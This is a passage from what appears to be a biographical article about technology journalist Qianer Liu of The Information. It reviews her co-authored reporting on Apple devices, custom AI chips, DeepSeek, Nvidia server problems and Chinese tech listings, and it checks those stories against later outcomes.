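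Twenty-four archived copies of the pages where The Information lists her work contain 52 different stories under her name, from April 2024 to the first half of 2026. She wrote 32 of them with others. Osawa co-wrote 16, Ma nine, Yang six and Gardizy four, with some stories counted more than once because they have three or four authors. Scott Thurm, Aaron Tilley, Theo Wayt and Kaya Yurieff co-wrote one each. The count leaves out short news items with no byline in the archive and at least six joint stories that appear elsewhere on the site, three with Ma and three with Osawa.

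News organisations rarely disclose which reporter found what, so any account of how these reporters divide the work is inference. The reporter who did most of the work is often named first, so the order of names is a weak clue. Ma's name comes before Liu's on eight of their nine stories in the count, while Liu's comes first on three of her four with Gardizy.

### Apple and custom chips, with Wayne Ma

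Ma was also based in Hong Kong. According to The Information's *Wayne Ma* page, he had spent ten years at Dow Jones Newswires and The Wall Street Journal in Singapore, Beijing and Hong Kong, covering subjects from oil trading to Chinese technology companies.

In spring 2024 Ma and Liu reported that Apple planned a thinner iPhone for the following year, and Apple released the iPhone Air in September 2025. Well before the launch, they wrote in The Information that the phone would have no physical SIM card, the chip that identifies a phone to its network, and that this could reduce sales in China. The iPhone Air uses an eSIM, which does the same job electronically. Chinese operators did not yet support eSIMs on phones, so Apple had to delay the mainland launch until October 2025 while the operators obtained approval. Soon afterwards Ma and Liu reported in The Information that Apple had delayed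 the next iPhone Air because of weak sales. They were right to warn about the SIM, but the phone also sold poorly outside China, so the SIM problem doesn't explain the next model's delay.

Liu most likely contributes contacts among Asian suppliers to the Apple stories. Suppliers learn of a product's design and sales early because Apple has to order the parts. That would fit *Apple Sharply Scales Back Production of Vision Pro*, in which Ma and Liu cited several people directly involved in building components for the $3,500 headset. They wrote that Apple had been cutting production since early summer 2024, might stop making that version by the end of the year, and was planning a cheaper model for possible release by the end of 2025. The cheaper model did not appear by then, and Apple instead updated the existing headset with a faster chip at the same price.

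Their other main subject was companies that design their own AI chips. A large buyer can tailor its own chips to its software and save money, because Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make. But design takes years, and a late chip may be obsolete when it arrives.

In December 2024 Ma and Liu reported that Apple was developing its first server chip made for AI, code-named Baltra, with the American chip company Broadcom. They cited three people with direct knowledge of the project, according to Capital Brief's *Apple teams with Broadcom for new AI chip, The Information says*. The chip would use TSMC's N3P process and be ready for mass production by 2026. Broadcom's shares rose more than 6 per cent that day.

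Later reports support the main finding. An article in Fortune described Baltra as an AI server project and said Apple was meanwhile using its high-end Mac chips for such work. It credited The Information with reporting Broadcom's involvement. The manufacturing details are less certain. In April 2026, TechNode's *Apple's self-designed AI server chip Baltra may be manufactured by TSMC* (2026) gave the process as N3E, an earlier version of TSMC's 3nm technology, and indicated that production had not yet begun.

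In June 2025 Ma and Liu reported in The Information that Microsoft's AI chip effort had fallen behind. According to Reuters' summary, mass production of the next Maia chip had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026, and the chip would perform well below Nvidia's Blackwell. Microsoft introduced the Maia 200 in January 2026, which fits the revised date. Ma and Liu later reported with Jyoti Mann, also in The Information, that Meta's chip design had run into problems too.

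Ma and Liu reported in The Information in 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was stepping up its own chip efforts. A Chinese company also needs a foundry that is allowed to make its chips, and within months TSMC decided to stop making AI chips for Chinese customers, which threatened the plans of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. The subject is close to Liu's usual work, and she may have contributed more to this reporting than to the stories about Apple.

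In September 2025, Ma, Tilley, Liu and Osawa wrote that OpenAI was hiring Apple's designers and manufacturing specialists to build its own devices, and had started to approach companies in Apple's Chinese supply chain. The story combined Ma's knowledge of Apple with reporting on Chinese manufacturers. It drew on ten current and former Apple employees and a review of LinkedIn profiles, according to The Information.

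TechCentral.ie's *Luxshare in talks with OpenAI to develop consumer device* (2025), citing The Information, reported that one of those suppliers, Luxshare, was already developing a prototype. One product under discussion resembled a smart speaker without a screen. Luxshare's shares rose 10 per cent, the Shenzhen exchange's usual daily limit. In January 2026, however, a Taiwanese newspaper reported that OpenAI had given the work to Foxconn to move production out of China, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Taps Foxconn to Build Jony Ive's AI Device, Drops Chinese Supplier* (2026).

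### Chinese AI companies, with Juro Osawa

Osawa, also in Hong Kong, covered Chinese technology for The Wall Street Journal before he joined The Information, according to the site's *Juro Osawa* page. He and Liu write mostly about companies that develop or sell AI models. Their best-known subject is DeepSeek. Chips were central to two of their 2025 stories about it, which is probably why Liu's name comes first on both.

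The first appeared in June under the headline "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls". According to Reuters' summary of the story, however, DeepSeek had not set a release date for R2, the successor to its R1 model, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. The controls mainly affected how widely R2 could be offered after its release. Employees of Chinese cloud companies expected that a shortage of Nvidia chips would make it hard to provide the model to many customers.

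DeepSeek released two substantial updates in the second half of 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, but no R2. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it had been trained with less computation. This supports the idea that a lack of chips was holding the company back, but DeepSeek did not blame the export controls, and a company may use less computation for other reasons, including cost.

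In late August, Liu and Osawa reported in The Information that DeepSeek had chosen Huawei chips to train some of its models. Training demands much more of a chip than running a finished model, because the processors have to exchange results continually and one failure can interrupt the whole job. Two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's for training while keeping Huawei's for running it.

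The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for smaller or less urgent models. When DeepSeek released V3.1, it said it had chosen a number format to suit upcoming Chinese chips, and in September it published software for running its next model on Huawei's chips. These steps show that DeepSeek was preparing for a future with fewer Nvidia chips, but not which chips it used for training.

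Their reporting on Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was easier to check because the company later had to publish its accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong. In summer 2025 they reported in The Information that Zhipu's first-half revenue had grown fourfold. The accounts showed revenue of about 191 million yuan ($27 million) for those six months, a little over four times the figure for the same period of 2024.

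Osawa and Liu have also covered the larger companies. In 2025 they explained in The Information how Alibaba had helped China overtake the United States in open-source AI. The strong position of Chinese open-weight models in 2026 supports that judgement. In 2026 they reported that Tencent had a "top-secret" project to build an AI agent into its messaging app, WeChat. The Information said the agent could help Tencent overtake Alibaba and ByteDance, presumably because so many people in China already use WeChat to pay, shop and book things.

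ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model, in China in February 2026. Citing two people with direct knowledge, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information on 14 March that the company had put the worldwide launch on hold because of copyright disputes with Hollywood studios and streaming services. This story did not involve chips, so Liu's work with Osawa evidently extends to AI companies in general.

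### Data-centre hardware, with Anissa Gardizy

Gardizy covers data centres and cloud computing. Her stories with Liu are about dealings between Asian manufacturers and their American customers. Presumably, Gardizy knew the buyers and Liu knew the suppliers.

Two of the four concern Nvidia's Blackwell servers. The largest version uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in one cabinet, or rack. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as several dozen homes, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that liquid has to carry away.

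In November 2024 Liu and Gardizy reported in The Information that customers were worried about a problem with the new servers. According to Reuters' summary, the chips overheated in the racks, and Nvidia had asked its suppliers to change the design several times. Nvidia told Reuters that such changes were a normal and expected part of engineering, and did not deny the overheating.

The reporters followed this in January 2025 with a story in The Information about delays from "glitchy" racks. According to Reuters' summary, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Nvidia still reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending that month. The faults therefore slowed some customers but did not stop Blackwell sales, although the total also includes smaller systems that did not have the same problems.

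OpenAI disputed their next story more directly. In June 2025 Gardizy and Liu reported in The Information that Google had convinced OpenAI to use its tensor processing units (TPUs), in a "win against Nvidia". Google designs these AI chips for its own services and rents them to other companies. OpenAI had begun renting them to help run ChatGPT and other products, according to Reuters' summary. Within days OpenAI told Reuters that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to deploy them at scale.

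Both sides agreed that OpenAI had access to the chips but differed over how much it planned to use them. The word "win" looks premature given OpenAI's reply, but the story was right that OpenAI was looking for alternatives. That autumn Liu and Gardizy reported in The Information that OpenAI was also working on chips with Arm, a British chip designer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

### TikTok, Temu and share listings, with Jing Yang

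Yang became The Information's Asia bureau chief in 2023. She was previously a senior correspondent for The Wall Street Journal in Hong Kong, where she covered Wall Street's expansion into China and Beijing's crackdown on technology platforms, according to The Information's *Jing Yang* page. Before that, she worked for Bloomberg News in Shanghai and the South China Morning Post. Three of Liu's four regular co-authors, including Yang, came from the Journal, as did The Information's founder.

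Yang's stories with Liu are mostly about money and ownership. In January 2025, days before a US law was due to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, they and Osawa wrote in The Information that the decision rested with ByteDance's "elusive" founder. Yang and Liu later examined what ByteDance's 2024 revenue showed about TikTok's importance to the company. With Osawa, they reported that ByteDance was seeking up to $800 million for its car marketplace.

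Yang, Liu and Wayt reported that Temu, the Chinese-owned discount shopping site, was testing a search advertising business like Amazon's, in which sellers pay for a prominent place in the results. Liu's time at Lazada, another online marketplace, may have helped her with the story, but no published source connects the two.

In January 2026 Yang and Liu wrote in The Information about the "sky-high" valuations of Chinese AI companies going public. Zhipu and MiniMax had just listed in Hong Kong. Xu valued Zhipu at about $9 billion and MiniMax at about $14 billion in *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*. Both valuations were far below the roughly $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI, but they were high relative to the companies' sales. Zhipu's was about 170 times its annual revenue, based on its rate for the first half of 2025. Yang's experience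 in financial reporting suits this subject, and Liu had already written about Zhipu's sales with Osawa.

### Staff changes in 2026

Ma left The Information in 2026, and the site hired Phoebe Liu to lead its Nvidia coverage. Ma's departure ended a partnership with Qianer Liu that had produced at least 12 stories. Their last known stories together, on a wearable AI pin from Apple and on Meta's chips, date from early that year.

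It is harder to tell whether the changes affected what Qianer Liu covers. She was still reporting on Nvidia's plans for China in August and September, so she did not hand over that coverage, at least at first. She and Phoebe Liu have no known joint stories.

Claudia Chong, the site's new reporter on data centres in China, may become another co-author. Chong worked on ByteDance's language-model training operations in Singapore, according to Talking Biz News. Before that she spent nearly six years at The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, and won an award for investigating the country's largest money-laundering case.
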